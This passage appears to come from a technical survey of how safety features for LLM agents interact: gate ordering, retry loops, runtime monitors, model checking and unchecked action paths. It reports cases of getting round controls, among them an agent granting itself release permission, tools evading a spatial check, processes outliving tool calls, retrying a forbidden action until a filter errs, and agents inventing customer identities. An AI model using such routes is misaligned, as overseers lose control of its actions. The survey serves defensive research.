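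A new price changes the order's value, which the authority gate judges. If all three gates judge the original order in a single pass, the authority gate approves or rejects a value that the executed order won't have. In one test case, an order was worth 31.06 at the wrong price and 40.02 at the corrected price, and the agent's limit was 35.54. The authority gate accepted 31.06, the evidence gate corrected the price, and the order went ahead at 40.02, above the limit. The strictest verdict was "substitute", so the rule for combining verdicts had worked as intended.

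If the wrong price is too high, the authority gate can make the opposite error and hold an order that would have been within the limit after correction.

Besanson uses a graph to describe the problem. Let a be an action, G_j(a) gate j's verdict on it, and ρ_i(a) the action after gate i has rewritten it. The graph has an arrow from i to j if G_j(a) ≠ G_j(ρ_i(a)) for some action a that can occur. In the stock example, arrows lead from the evidence gate to the other two. In the approval and redaction example, one arrow leads from redaction to approval.

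If a rewriting feature has no outgoing arrows, a single pass is safe. A single pass can also be safe when there is an arrow, because the verdict may change only for actions that some other gate holds anyway. A developer can find possible arrows without running a search by listing the fields each feature changes and the fields each feature reads. Any overlap is a possible arrow, and Besanson advises treating the earlier verdict as stale. If the list may be incomplete, he recommends checking everything again.

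### Checking the final action again

Besanson's protocol has two phases:

1. The evidence gate runs and, if necessary, substitutes a value. The software then recalculates everything that depends on that value. In a version of the system where the resource gate can shrink orders, it does so now if the corrected order is over budget, and the software recalculates again.
2. Every gate, including the evidence gate, judges the resulting order, and the strictest verdict applies.

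The protocol is sound because the order that runs is the one that every gate judged in phase 2, and under the strictest-verdict rule a single objection would have held it. This depends on seven assumptions, listed here with an example of how an agent could break each one:

| Assumption | How an agent could break it |
|---|---|
| A gate always returns the same verdict for the same action, evidence, context and stored state | A neural filter samples its answers, so it may accept what it has just rejected |
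| The number of rewrites is limited | Two features keep undoing each other's changes |
| Correcting an action twice has the same effect as correcting it once | A summariser shortens its own summary again |
| The substituted value passes the evidence gate's checks | A redactor replaces a name with a code that matches its own pattern for account numbers |
| The software recalculates everything that depends on a changed value | The price changes but the order total doesn't |
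| Every relevant gate judges the final action | An approval gate reuses the answer a person gave to an earlier draft |
| Nothing the gates rely on changes between the last check and execution | Two helper agents check the same remaining budget, and both spend it |

The theorem assumes that every gate judges the final action, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, so it is mainly useful as a checklist. The neural filter and the helper agents are probably the hardest cases for real agents, because rearranging the stack doesn't help with either.

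Besanson tested the protocol in 30 simulations on public retail data, with artificial errors inserted. No executed order violated any gate when the software used both phases. In the simulation he reports in most detail, a single pass let through 239 violations in 10,164 decisions. He had set the limits between the wrong and the corrected order values, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often real systems fail.

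Besanson is the paper's only author and calls it a mechanism demonstration. The tests don't call a language model, and only automated agents have reviewed the paper. The mechanism is simple enough to check by hand, and the examples are convincing as demonstrations of it.

### Two features that both rewrite

The order of the features matters even more when two rewrite the same action. Suppose an agent wants to buy 100 units and has a budget of 100. One feature corrects the price, and another cuts the quantity to the most the budget allows.

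| Prices | Correct the price first | Check the budget first |
|---|---|---|
| False price 1, true price 2 | 50 units, spending 100 | 100 units, spending 200 |
| False price 2, true price 1 | 100 units, spending 100 | 50 units, spending 50 |

In the upper row, the price correction acts first and raises the cost to 200, so the budget feature cuts the order to 50 units. If the budget feature acts first, it calculates a cost of 100 and changes nothing. The correction then doubles the spending to 200.

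A final check would hold that order because 200 is over the budget, so the agent would buy nothing, whereas it would have bought 50 units under the other sequence. In the lower row, the final check passes, and nobody notices that half the order is missing. The final check enforces the limits, but it doesn't make the two sequences equivalent.

Besanson looked for such cases with a program that tried three values each for the quantity, the false price, the true price, the cost budget and the carbon budget, which gives a grid of 3⁵ = 243 inputs. The program applied the real rewriting functions in both sequences, and the results differed for 86 inputs. In one case, with a cost budget of 60, the final orders were worth 50 in one sequence and 100 in the other. The results also differed for 150 of 200 random inputs between the grid values.

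These proportions depend on the values he chose, and a single disagreement would have shown that the order matters. The program checks every input in its grid, but it compares two results for each input and doesn't explore runs as a model checker does, so it can't reveal a failure that develops over several actions.

Besanson concludes that developers should treat the order in which rewriting features run as part of the policy, and should document it, version it and make it available for audit. His own system always corrects the evidence first. With three or more rewriting features, a change by one can require an earlier one to run again, and he does not settle whether this rewriting always ends.

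A rewriting feature that keeps state can also carry an error from one action to another. Besanson's evidence gate stores the prices it accepts and later uses them as replacements. If it accepts a wrong but plausible price, it may use that price to "correct" later orders. In simulations of daily ordering, this happened an average of 14.7 times per simulation. Trusting a price only after three consecutive consistent readings reduced the average to 0.2, and using the median of three readings reduced it to 1.8. Rechecking the final action doesn't help, because none of the gates can detect that the price is wrong.

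### Monitors that stop, withhold or replace actions

Theorists studied how to combine monitors long before LLM agents existed. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. One example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its monitor needs only two states, one for before the program first reads a file and one for after.

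Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far, not to future steps or to other runs the program might have made. Schneider proves that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. For example, it can enforce a maximum waiting time, but not the rule that nobody is denied access forever.

When several of these monitors run on the same program, they enforce all their rules, because they only remove runs. This also applies to filters that only block. Schneider adds that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from stopping. That is reasonable for a single monitor, which can substitute a step that its own rule allows. But with several monitors, the replacement may be a step that another monitor would have stopped, as happened with the corrected price.

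Researchers later developed edit automata, which can suppress actions and insert others, and so can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose every deletion must eventually have a log entry. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce this rule properly, because stopping before the deletion forbids all deletions, and stopping afterwards leaves one without an entry. An edit automaton can withhold the deletion until the agent has written the entry, and then release both. This is harder with an LLM agent, because the model may wait for the deletion's result before it writes the entry.

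*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2021) extends earlier work by Pinisetty and Tripakis on combining monitors that withhold events. Each monitor releases the longest initial part of the event sequence that satisfies its property. The monitors can run in series, where one receives what the other releases, or in parallel, where both receive the original sequence and the software combines their outputs.

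Suppose one monitor releases actions only in complete pairs and another only in complete groups of three, and the agent proposes four actions. If the monitors run in series with the pair monitor first, it passes on all four and the other releases three, which breaks the pair rule. Running them in parallel and taking the shorter output also gives three. The system can satisfy both rules by releasing actions only when both monitors would release everything proposed so far, which here means waiting for six actions. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that this works for all regular properties, those a finite automaton can recognise.

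A serial arrangement also works if the first monitor enforces a safety property. Any initial part of an acceptable sequence is then acceptable too, so the next monitor can't violate the property by cutting the sequence short. But all these monitors pass events on unchanged, so the proofs don't cover redaction or price correction.

*A Principled Approach to Policy Composition for Runtime Enforcement Mechanisms* (Carter, 2012) comes closer to covering guardrails that rewrite actions. Its policies can return an alternative event as well as a grant or a denial, and it uses truth tables to define how these results combine. Each table must specify what happens when one policy returns a replacement and another has granted only the original event.

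Some monitors can neither stop nor wait, because the system has to do something at every step. For such monitors, *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) proves that a safety property is enforceable exactly when every acceptable state has at least one event that leads to another acceptable state. Two rules can each meet this condition even though their combination does not, as would happen with the calendar agent's notification rule and the ban on e-mail after listing events. A program can detect this for two finite-state rules by examining their combined states, but no algorithm can do so for arbitrary rules.

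### Three monitors that work better together

Combining features can also prevent failures that each would miss alone. In October 2026, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested three monitors on a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*). The spatial monitor checks where aircraft and patient records may go, the temporal monitor checks the order and timing of actions, and the semantic monitor checks what free text says.

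In one attack, an aircraft receives a protective medical marking, somebody mentions ammunition in the text of its cargo list, and the aircraft crosses the front line. Each step looks acceptable by itself, so the software can refuse the crossing only if it knows the aircraft's location, its earlier marking, and the text of its cargo list.

The monitors return "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated", and the strictest verdict wins. "Presumably" means that the verdict rests on a heuristic.

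| Monitors in use | Successful attacks out of nine |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Any one | 7 |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 |
| Temporal and semantic | 4 |
| Spatial and semantic | 3 |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 1 |
| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0 |

None of these combinations refused any of the nine harmless runs.

Each monitor stopped two attacks on its own, so separately they could stop at most six of the nine. The full set stops more because the semantic monitor labels records that contain patient data, and the other two need those labels to identify the records their rules protect. The semantic monitor therefore has to run first, even though no monitor rewrites an action. The labels change the other monitors' input, so the proof that order doesn't matter applies only after the records are labeled. Besanson's gates don't share information like this,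 and his combined stack detected only the kinds of error that at least one gate could detect alone.

Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks themselves, against their own rules. With only nine attacks, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 29.9%. They also generated 400 scenarios by varying the details of seven families of attacks and harmless runs. In these scenarios, the full set of guardrails missed no attacks, while the best pair missed 27.7%. The semantic monitor is a fixed list of cue words, so an attacker could get past it by paraphrasing.

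They also found ways around the monitors. Three tools could place a record somewhere without triggering the spatial check, and the agent could grant itself permission to release records. They fixed both problems and reran the tests. In the cases where the agent forged permission, the temporal monitor accepted it, but the spatial monitor still blocked the action.

These monitors refuse actions instead of rewriting them. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and can propose another action, which all three monitors then check, so no verdict on an earlier version carries over. Kekatos and colleagues tested this with a scripted planner in 400 simulated missions. The monitors refused at least one action in 308 missions, and the planner still delivered the record in a permitted way in 248 of them. In the other 60, it could not reach any permitted destination. The median overhead was two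 extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. A language model may recover less reliably than a planner scripted to respond to each kind of refusal, but for many features, refusing with a reason seems to be an alternative to rewriting that adds little work.

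## Combinations that stop an agent from finishing

An agent that never sends anything satisfies both rules in the approval and redaction example. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking actions before they run, calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless". It therefore scores verifiers on the share of actions that are both admitted and correct, and on how rarely an admitted action silently does the wrong thing.

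Both numbers describe single actions. An agent can also get stuck when every verdict is correct, and finding such cases requires checking a liveness property over whole runs.

### A refusal treated as a fault

Suppose an agent proposes one action and has two features. A blocker refuses forbidden actions and returns an error. A retry controller catches errors and sends the same call again, with no limit. The requirement is:

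G (proposed → F (done ∨ reported)): every proposed action is eventually done, or the agent eventually receives a report that it failed.

The base system satisfies this property because the tool either works or returns an error that the software adds to the conversation. With only the blocker installed, the software adds any refusal to the conversation in the same way. With only the retry controller installed, the software repeats a failed call until it works, so the property holds as long as the tool eventually works.

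Now install both, with the retry controller outside the blocker, so that it receives the blocker's errors and sends each repeated call through the blocker again:

| State | Position | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | 1, 2 |
| 1 | at the blocker | permitted | 3 |
| 2 | at the blocker | forbidden | 4 |
| 3 | at the tool | permitted | 5, 6 |
| 4 | error at the retry controller | forbidden | 2 |
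| 5 | done | permitted | 5 |
| 6 | error at the retry controller | permitted | 1 |

The retry controller treats the errors in both state 4 and state 6 as temporary faults, so a forbidden action cycles between states 2 and 4 forever. The controller reports no errors to the agent. Because the forbidden action never runs, a test that checks only whether forbidden actions run would pass.

This is a feature interaction of the same kind as the two telephone services that forward a call to each other.

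### Fairness assumptions

The table contains another cycle, 1 → 3 → 6 → 1, in which the tool fails every time. Engineers usually exclude such runs with a fairness assumption, which says that something that keeps getting the chance to happen will eventually happen. Weak fairness covers only steps that stay possible without interruption. Strong fairness also covers steps that become possible again and again. Here the tool can succeed only in state 3, and the run keeps leaving state 3, so excluding this cycle takes strong fairness:

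G F called → G F succeeds: if the agent calls the tool infinitely often, the tool succeeds infinitely often.

The model checker then checks only runs that satisfy the assumption. These still include the cycle between 2 and 4. The agent never calls the tool in that run, so the "if" part of the assumption is false and the run counts as fair. No assumption about the tool can rule out the cycle, because the tool plays no part in it.

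An engineer could remove the cycle by assuming that the blocker is also fair, meaning that it eventually allows anything it checks often enough. This assumption is false for a fixed list of rules but may be true for a neural filter that samples its answers. The second case is worse, because the retry controller would repeat a forbidden action until the filter made a mistake. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly allowed, the action is more likely than not to run within 69 attempts.

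Assuming that a person eventually answers an approval gate is also a fairness assumption, and it fails if the agent is scheduled to run at night when nobody is there. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions for the software around a language model, drawn mainly from building one such program. One is that an unattended run should immediately refuse any action that needs approval and report that nobody is there to give it. That ends the wait, but the retry controller above would then retry the refused action forever.

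### Two repairs

One repair is to label each error as a refusal or a fault and retry only faults. State 4 then leads to a new state, "reported". The cycle through the tool remains, so the property still depends on the tool being fair.

The labels can be hard to get right. Joshi points out that an overloaded service, a short rate limit and an exhausted usage limit can all return the same status code. The agent should wait a few seconds for the first, wait about a minute for the second, and stop until the stated reset time for the third. Software then has to rely on the wording of the message, and one like "Weekly limit, try again in two days" can match a phrase meant for short limits.

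In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) let the agent try again when a checker rejects its work, and stop the run when the checker itself is broken. This looks like the opposite of the retry controller's rule, but both rules make sense because their agent produces new work after a rejection, while the retry controller sends the same call again. They found that 24 of their own checkers wrongly reported being unable to judge when the agent's work was empty or malformed, so an agent that produced a broken file was cut off instead of being told to fix it.

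The other repair is to limit the number of attempts and report the failure when they run out. This requires adding a counter to the model. If the limit is m attempts and the counter resets once the action is done or reported, the system has 5m + 4 reachable states. With both repairs, a forbidden action gets only one attempt, and the number of reachable states falls to 3m + 6.

| System | Reachable states | Is every action done or reported? |
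|---|---|---|
| Blocker only | 7 | yes |
| Retry controller only | 7 | yes, if the tool is fair |
| Both | 7 | no, even if the tool is fair |
| Both, retrying only faults | 8 | yes, if the tool is fair |
| Both, with at most three attempts | 19 | yes |
| Both, with both repairs | 15 | yes |

With one counter and a limit of 50 attempts, the last two rows would still have only 254 and 156 states. An engineer who only wants to know whether the run ends can leave out the counter, allow the retry controller to give up after any failure, and assume that it eventually does. This model has nine states whatever the limit, but it cannot show how many attempts the agent makes.

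A limit also simplifies the check. With three attempts, every run reaches "done" or "reported" within ten steps, so a bounded search is enough. The check needs no fairness assumption about success, but it does assume that each call returns.

Putting the retry controller inside the blocker, where it receives only the tool's errors, would also break the cycle. But retries would then skip the blocker, which is a problem if whether it should block a call depends on something that changes, such as the remaining budget.

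### Limits that reset or multiply

Bhardwaj and colleagues study agents whose work passes through several steps, each with its own checker and its own cap on attempts. A failed step can send the work back to an earlier one, and the attempt count resets for every step that runs again. Because of these resets, counting attempts is not enough to prove that the run ends.

The proof tracks two numbers, the repair rounds left in the whole run and the attempts left in the current round. Each attempt lowers the number of attempts left. Sending work back raises that number but uses up a repair round, and nothing restores repair rounds. If step v may make mᵥ attempts per round and the run may have R repair rounds, the total number of attempts is at most (R + 1) × Σ mᵥ. For example, four steps with three attempts each and two repair rounds can make at most 36 attempts, a limit the developer can calculate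 before starting the agent.

R has to be a single repair limit for the whole run. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each step has its own limit, two steps could keep repairing each other indefinitely without either reaching its limit. This can happen only if a repair also restores the repair counters, because otherwise the limits would eventually run out. A crash can also erase a counter held in memory. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the code that reads the number of repair rounds from a saved log, their test ran forever because the count started again after each restart. A finite model of a retry controller should therefore include a restart as a possible step.

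The proof assumes that every call to the agent and the checker returns, and it excludes runs that are waiting for a person's approval. It also does not show that the agent achieves anything. One of the loops it covers used up all its attempts and stopped every time it ran, as proved, but the agent program had been returning empty output and the log did not record this. For this reason, "done or reported" is a more useful property than "the run ends".

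Retry limits in different layers can multiply. In Joshi's program, the code that sends requests to the model makes up to three attempts, and the loop around it runs up to six times. When a test setup returned "overloaded" for every request, the program sent 18 requests and stopped after about 260 seconds. During that time it displayed a stop time ten minutes after the start and a count that never went above "try 2 of 10". The displayed time came from a separate deadline and would have been correct if that deadline had been the only limit.

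These findings are about one program, which its author both built and assessed. They are believable partly because they are unflattering. The program passed 11 of 30 checklist items and failed 14, and the other five were not tested.

### The language model as a retry controller

Even if the software never repeats a refused call, the language model may propose it again. According to Joshi, a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. The refusal message should name who or what refused and say that the action was not performed. For strict rules, it should also forbid workarounds. Another option is to end the agent's turn after several refusals, though Joshi leaves open how many. Joshi also leaves open whether models retry a refused action in different words.

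The opposite mistake, treating an interruption as a refusal, also stops work. If a user presses Stop while an approval request is open, some software sends the model the message "denied, do not retry". Nobody refused the action, but the model may now avoid it for the rest of the task.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to being blocked. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop with written policies. In the simplest design, the model acts directly. In another, a verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, checks each proposed action against the policy and returns rejected ones with a reason.

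For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier blocked 94.1% of the proposals that broke the policy. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without breaking a rule:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
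| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was close to zero without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one, so the table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "enforcement reduces" safe completion. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because it comes from one study in a narrow domain and they found no confidence intervals for the headline figures. Nobody has replicated those figures exactly. Two other benchmarks show a similar gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks, but the clearer of the two did not involve blocking.

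Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. Dantas and colleagues attribute the inventions to agents trying to get around a block, but nothing was blocking the agent in this run. The verifier might not have helped, because its prompt told it to approve every search for a customer's identity. That instruction is reasonable because the agent has to search before it can identify anyone, but it also lets invented names through.

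### Whether this is a feature interaction

The low rate of safe completion is not a feature interaction under the broken-property definition, because there is only one safety feature and the base system already violates the property. The better explanation is that the base system is weak and the verifier doesn't check where identifiers come from. Sah and colleagues propose a check that would reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result.

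Part of the result does concern how the model responds to being blocked. Over 95% of the 2,414 series of rejections consisted of a single rejection, but in 28 episodes the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, so the model was repeating a refused action. After the third rejection, the software accepted the last proposal so that the conversation could continue. Unlike a limit that ends in a report, this limit guarantees progress by giving up safety.

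Rejections and tool errors may also interact. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks in episodes with neither, 18.7% with rejections only, 13.1% with tool errors only and 7.7% with both. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be about 10.5%. But difficult tasks probably produce more of both, so the comparison can't separate an interaction from the effect of task difficulty.

A finite model could let the language model propose any action at any time. A search would then quickly find the run with the invented name, the run in which a rejected action goes through on the third attempt, and, without that limit, a run in which the language model repeats the same refused proposal forever. The search would not show how often any of these runs occurs.

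It could also check AG EF finished, which means the agent can always still finish within the rules. "Finished" has to include handing the customer over to a person, because the agent should not change an order for a customer who won't identify themselves. If the property fails, the stack has made safe completion impossible, as the calendar agent's two conflicting rules would. If it holds but agents still rarely finish safely, the language model is failing to find a route that the rules permit.

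## Whether a guardrail stack can be reduced to a finite model

The small models used so far left out almost everything about the agent. The approval and redaction model had two kinds of text, and the retry model had two kinds of action, while a real agent can write any text at all. A proof about ten states is useful only if it carries over to the real agent, which depends on five premises:

1. A free choice among finitely many kinds of action can stand in for the language model.
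2. A filter's verdict can stand in for the filter.
3. Every action passes through the features meant to check it.
4. Finitely many values can represent the data that the features store.
5. It is enough to check one run at a time.

Each premise fails for some agents, and some failures are much more serious than others.

### Replacing the language model with a free choice

The engineer sorts all possible tool calls into a finite number of classes. Nobody can predict what a language model will do in every situation, so the model checker tries every class at every step.

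*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) shows one way to sort tool calls into a finite number of classes. Its tool, ContrAgent, applies a fixed list of yes-or-no tests to each call, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or whether the agent has used a tool more than a set number of times. Calls can contain unlimited different values, but n tests have at most 2ⁿ combinations of answers. For a refund policy, three tests could be enough: whether the call is a refund, whether somebody has approved it, and whether the amount is within the limit. These give at most eight classes. ContrAgent compiles each rule into a finite automaton that reads the answers, and uses the automata to supervise running agents and evaluate recorded runs. An engineer could use the same classes in a model for a model checker.

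Suppose h assigns a state of the model to each state of the real system. The model simulates the real system if three conditions hold:

- If s is an initial state of the real system, h(s) is an initial state of the model.
- If the real system can step from s to t, the model can step from h(s) to h(t).
- The facts that the property mentions are the same in s and h(s).

Any real run s₀, s₁, s₂, … then has a matching run h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … in the model, with the same facts at each step. A real run that broke the property would have a matching run that also broke it, so if the model checker finds that no run of the model breaks the property, no real run does either. Such a model is called an over-approximation, because it allows every run of the real system and possibly more. A free choice over-approximates any language model, provided that every possible tool call falls into some class,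 which a catch-all class for unexpected calls ensures.

Treating the language model's output as a free choice can be too pessimistic, because the model checker may return a run that the real system can't perform. For example, it might report that the agent e-mails a customer's passport number to a stranger, although the e-mail tool accepts only staff addresses. The engineer can fix this false alarm by adding the address restriction to the finite model. It is a bad idea to remove a run just because the language model is expected never to behave that way, since the safety features are meant to handle unexpected behavior.

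Properties that require only some run to succeed, such as `AG EF finished`, don't carry over from the finite model to the real system, because the real language model may never take a route that the finite model allows. But if no run of the finite model ever finishes, no real run does either.

A free choice also saves the engineer from predicting how an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran a small agent on 389 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in tool results, once with a neural filter and once without. With a filter built on a 3-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded only without the filter on 34 tasks and only with it on five. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a filter as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does next. A model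 fitted to the agent's behaviour without a filter could miss such reactions, but a free choice already includes them.

### Replacing a filter with its verdict

A neural filter is too complex to model in detail, so the engineer keeps only its verdict, as a variable called `flagged`. If the filter can make mistakes, the model also needs a separate variable, `harmful`, and the model checker tries all four combinations of the two. Suppose the software blocks every flagged action:

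- G ¬(executed ∧ flagged) holds: the software never executes a flagged action.
- G ¬(executed ∧ harmful) fails: the filter may not flag a harmful action, and the software then executes it.

The first property is worth checking, even though it does not measure the filter's accuracy. It fails if another feature can execute an action despite the flag, or if a rewrite turns an accepted action into one that the filter would have flagged. To prove the second property, the engineer has to assume G (harmful → flagged), which means the filter flags every harmful action. The proof therefore depends on an assumption that no model checker can test.

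A modeler can often separate the results that depend on a filter's accuracy from those that don't. In the approval and redaction example, the redactor turned every secret text into a clean one. If it can miss a secret, the system with redaction before approval has ten reachable states instead of seven, and it no longer satisfies the property that no secret text leaves. But the agent still sends only text that the person approved, because the person sees the text after redaction. The argument for putting redaction first therefore doesn't depend on the redactor's accuracy.

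Some rules can be modelled without an assumption about a filter's accuracy. Ray's example is an assistant that sends e-mail and makes payments. It must not exceed a daily limit on transfers to any recipient, and it must send nothing after the user revokes its access. Software can read the amounts and the revocation directly, so for these rules `harmful` and `flagged` can be the same variable. A third rule forbids sending personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Detecting personal data requires interpreting the text, and Ray assumes that only a fallible filter can do this.

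A developer could try to replace the assumption that "the filter flags every harmful action" with a guaranteed limit on the filter's error rate. Ray tried this with 23 language models as filters, using 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them malicious. The method uses some of the malicious examples to set a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a chosen target. With a 5% target, every filter had to block everything because the samples contained too few malicious examples to justify a less strict threshold. With a 10% target, a filter using Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

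The test may understate how well the filters work, because they received only the instructions and not the tool calls or earlier steps. But even with better filters, the guarantee would apply only if future harmful actions resembled the examples used to set the threshold, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

### Whether every action passes a check

Complete mediation means that no action reaches the outside world without passing through the features meant to check it. If the real agent can execute an unchecked action and the model has no such step, the model leaves out some real runs, and a property proved for the model may fail in those runs. This error is worse than making the agent's free choice of actions too broad, which produces false alarms.

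Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari built guardscope to find such paths. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent can act and work out which of them a control can check from a given position. A gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP checks one path, the agent software's own permission check covers five, and a control in the operating system's kernel could check 13. Five paths avoid every control outside the kernel:

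- file and network operations that a tool's code performs directly
- traffic through a local helper program
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- processes that keep running after the tool call has returned
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent's software

Adding a gateway to a permission check therefore gives developers more information about the actions they already check, but it doesn't cover these five paths.

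Toyoda and colleagues then measured some of this on real agent software. They replayed the same 15 actions each time, without a language model, and compared each control's log with the record from a kernel sensor. Used together, a permission check and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, missed all seven tool calls and one network message but checked the other seven actions. Combining the two arrangements should cover 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues don't report testing that.

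The 15 actions use only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage figures come from analysis of the designs. An action also counts as "checked" if it reached the control, even if the control made the wrong decision. The measurements are still good evidence that deployed agents often lack complete mediation, since most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified sit in the positions with narrower coverage.

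Developers can also remove a path instead of checking it. In some of the tests, the network blocked all direct connections, which stopped both actions that tried to open one. Blocking a path is as good as checking it for proving that nothing unapproved gets out. Blocking paths is much easier for an agent with a few narrow tools than for one with a command line.

### Reducing stored data to finitely many values

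Controllers store numbers, which can take infinitely many values. Suppose an agent may spend at most 100 in total. It proposes an amount v, which can be any positive whole number. The controller accepts the payment if `spent` + v ≤ 100, and the software then pays and adds v to `spent`. A search through every possible value of v would never finish.

Predicate abstraction replaces the numbers with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. The engineer might start with just one: is spent ≤ 100? The model checker then reports a violation:

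1. The agent proposes an amount.
2. The controller accepts it.
3. The payment takes the total above 100.

The abstract model allows this run because it doesn't store how the proposed amount relates to the total. A solver looks for actual numbers that fit the run, but none exist, because spent + v would have to be at most 100 at step 2 and more than 100 at step 3 with no change in between. The violation is therefore a false alarm, and the contradiction suggests that the model should also track whether spent + v ≤ 100.

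With both questions, the model has three reachable states: the agent has proposed an amount within the limit, the agent has proposed an amount over the limit, or the controller has accepted an amount within the limit. The total does not exceed 100 in any of them, so the property holds for payments of every size. Engineers call this loop of checking the model, testing the counterexample and adding questions "counterexample-guided abstraction refinement".

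The same procedure also finds real faults. Suppose two helper agents share the budget. The model checker again reports a run that exceeds the limit, but this time the solver finds amounts that make the run possible. Both helpers propose payments of 60 before either has paid, the controller accepts both, and the total reaches 120. The developer could fix this by having the controller reserve the money when it accepts a payment.

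For some systems, refinement can go on forever, with each new question leading to another false alarm. Ray proves that many ordinary limits need no refinement. If a counter only increases and the rules compare it only with fixed numbers, the model can replace the count n with min(n, C + 1), where C is the largest of those numbers, because no rule can distinguish between values above C. For a single cap of 100, 102 values are enough, and the result is exact, so there are no false alarms.

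Separate caps for each recipient are no harder to model, even if the number of recipients is unlimited. Payments to a single recipient are enough to break that recipient's cap, so the model needs only one recipient. Daily limits work the same way, with a new counter for each recipient and day, but the software then needs a trusted clock to determine the day.

#### When no algorithm can decide

Ray also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a policy's forbidden state is reachable if the policy language allows two counters that can go up and down and lets rules test whether each is zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so Ray constructs a policy whose forbidden state is reachable exactly when a given program halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for every policy would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

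Rules of this sort are easy to write by accident. The rule "Total refunds may never exceed total payments" compares two counters that only increase, but the difference between them can rise and fall. A policy language that allows comparisons between counters can therefore have the same problem, even if its counters never decrease.

The negative result is mainly a reason to choose the policy language carefully. It rules out an algorithm that can analyse every policy in the language, but an engineer may still be able to analyse a particular one. A controller can also enforce any of these policies while the agent runs, because it only has to work out the next step. If the developer limits both counters to a million, the system becomes finite, although roughly 10¹² combinations of counter values may be too many to search one by one.

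### Properties that compare two runs

All the properties so far describe what may happen in a single run, but rules about information often don't fit that form. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell other people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 on a day when the user has an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 on a day with the same free slots when the meeting is a confidential job interview. Anyone who knows this habit can learn about the interview from the slot offered.

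Neither run breaks a rule by itself, since both slots were free and the assistant was allowed to offer either. The violation is that the offer depended on something it shouldn't have depended on. In simplified form, the property says that for any two runs t and t′:

task(t) = task(t′) and allowed(t) = allowed(t′) ⇒ disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)

If two runs have the same task and the same information that the assistant may use, they must disclose the same things. A single run can't violate this property, because a violation requires two runs that disclose different things. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation, however capable it is. A monitor could avoid missing violations by blocking every message after the assistant has read the reason for a busy slot, but it would also block many harmless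 messages.

Pandey and colleagues showed versions of this example to nine language models. When the models judged each action separately, eight of them blocked nothing in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 harmless control trials. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six published guardrails and found that none compares runs, though they judged this from the published designs without running the software.

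A model checker can handle the property by searching two copies of the system side by side, a technique called self-composition. Both copies start with the same task and the same permitted information, but their hidden information may differ. The checker looks for a pair of states in which the two copies have disclosed different things. The absence of such a pair is an ordinary safety property of the combined system, although a model with ten states can have up to 100 pairs. Pandey and colleagues used the technique to generate the scheduling example automatically.

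Replacing the language model with a free choice causes a problem for self-composition, because the two copies can offer different slots even when their hidden information is identical, so the model checker will always report a violation. The engineer must therefore require the language model to make the same choice in both copies whenever its input is the same, counting the random numbers used for sampling as part of the input. With this rule, the property holds if the reason for the busy slot never reaches the language model. If the reason does reach it, the two inputs differ and the model checker reports a possible leak.

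In practice, a finite model can establish that the software withheld information from the language model, but not that the language model received the information and ignored it. To address this, Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each message from the permitted information alone. This requires an extra execution and gives up any benefit from the rest of the context.

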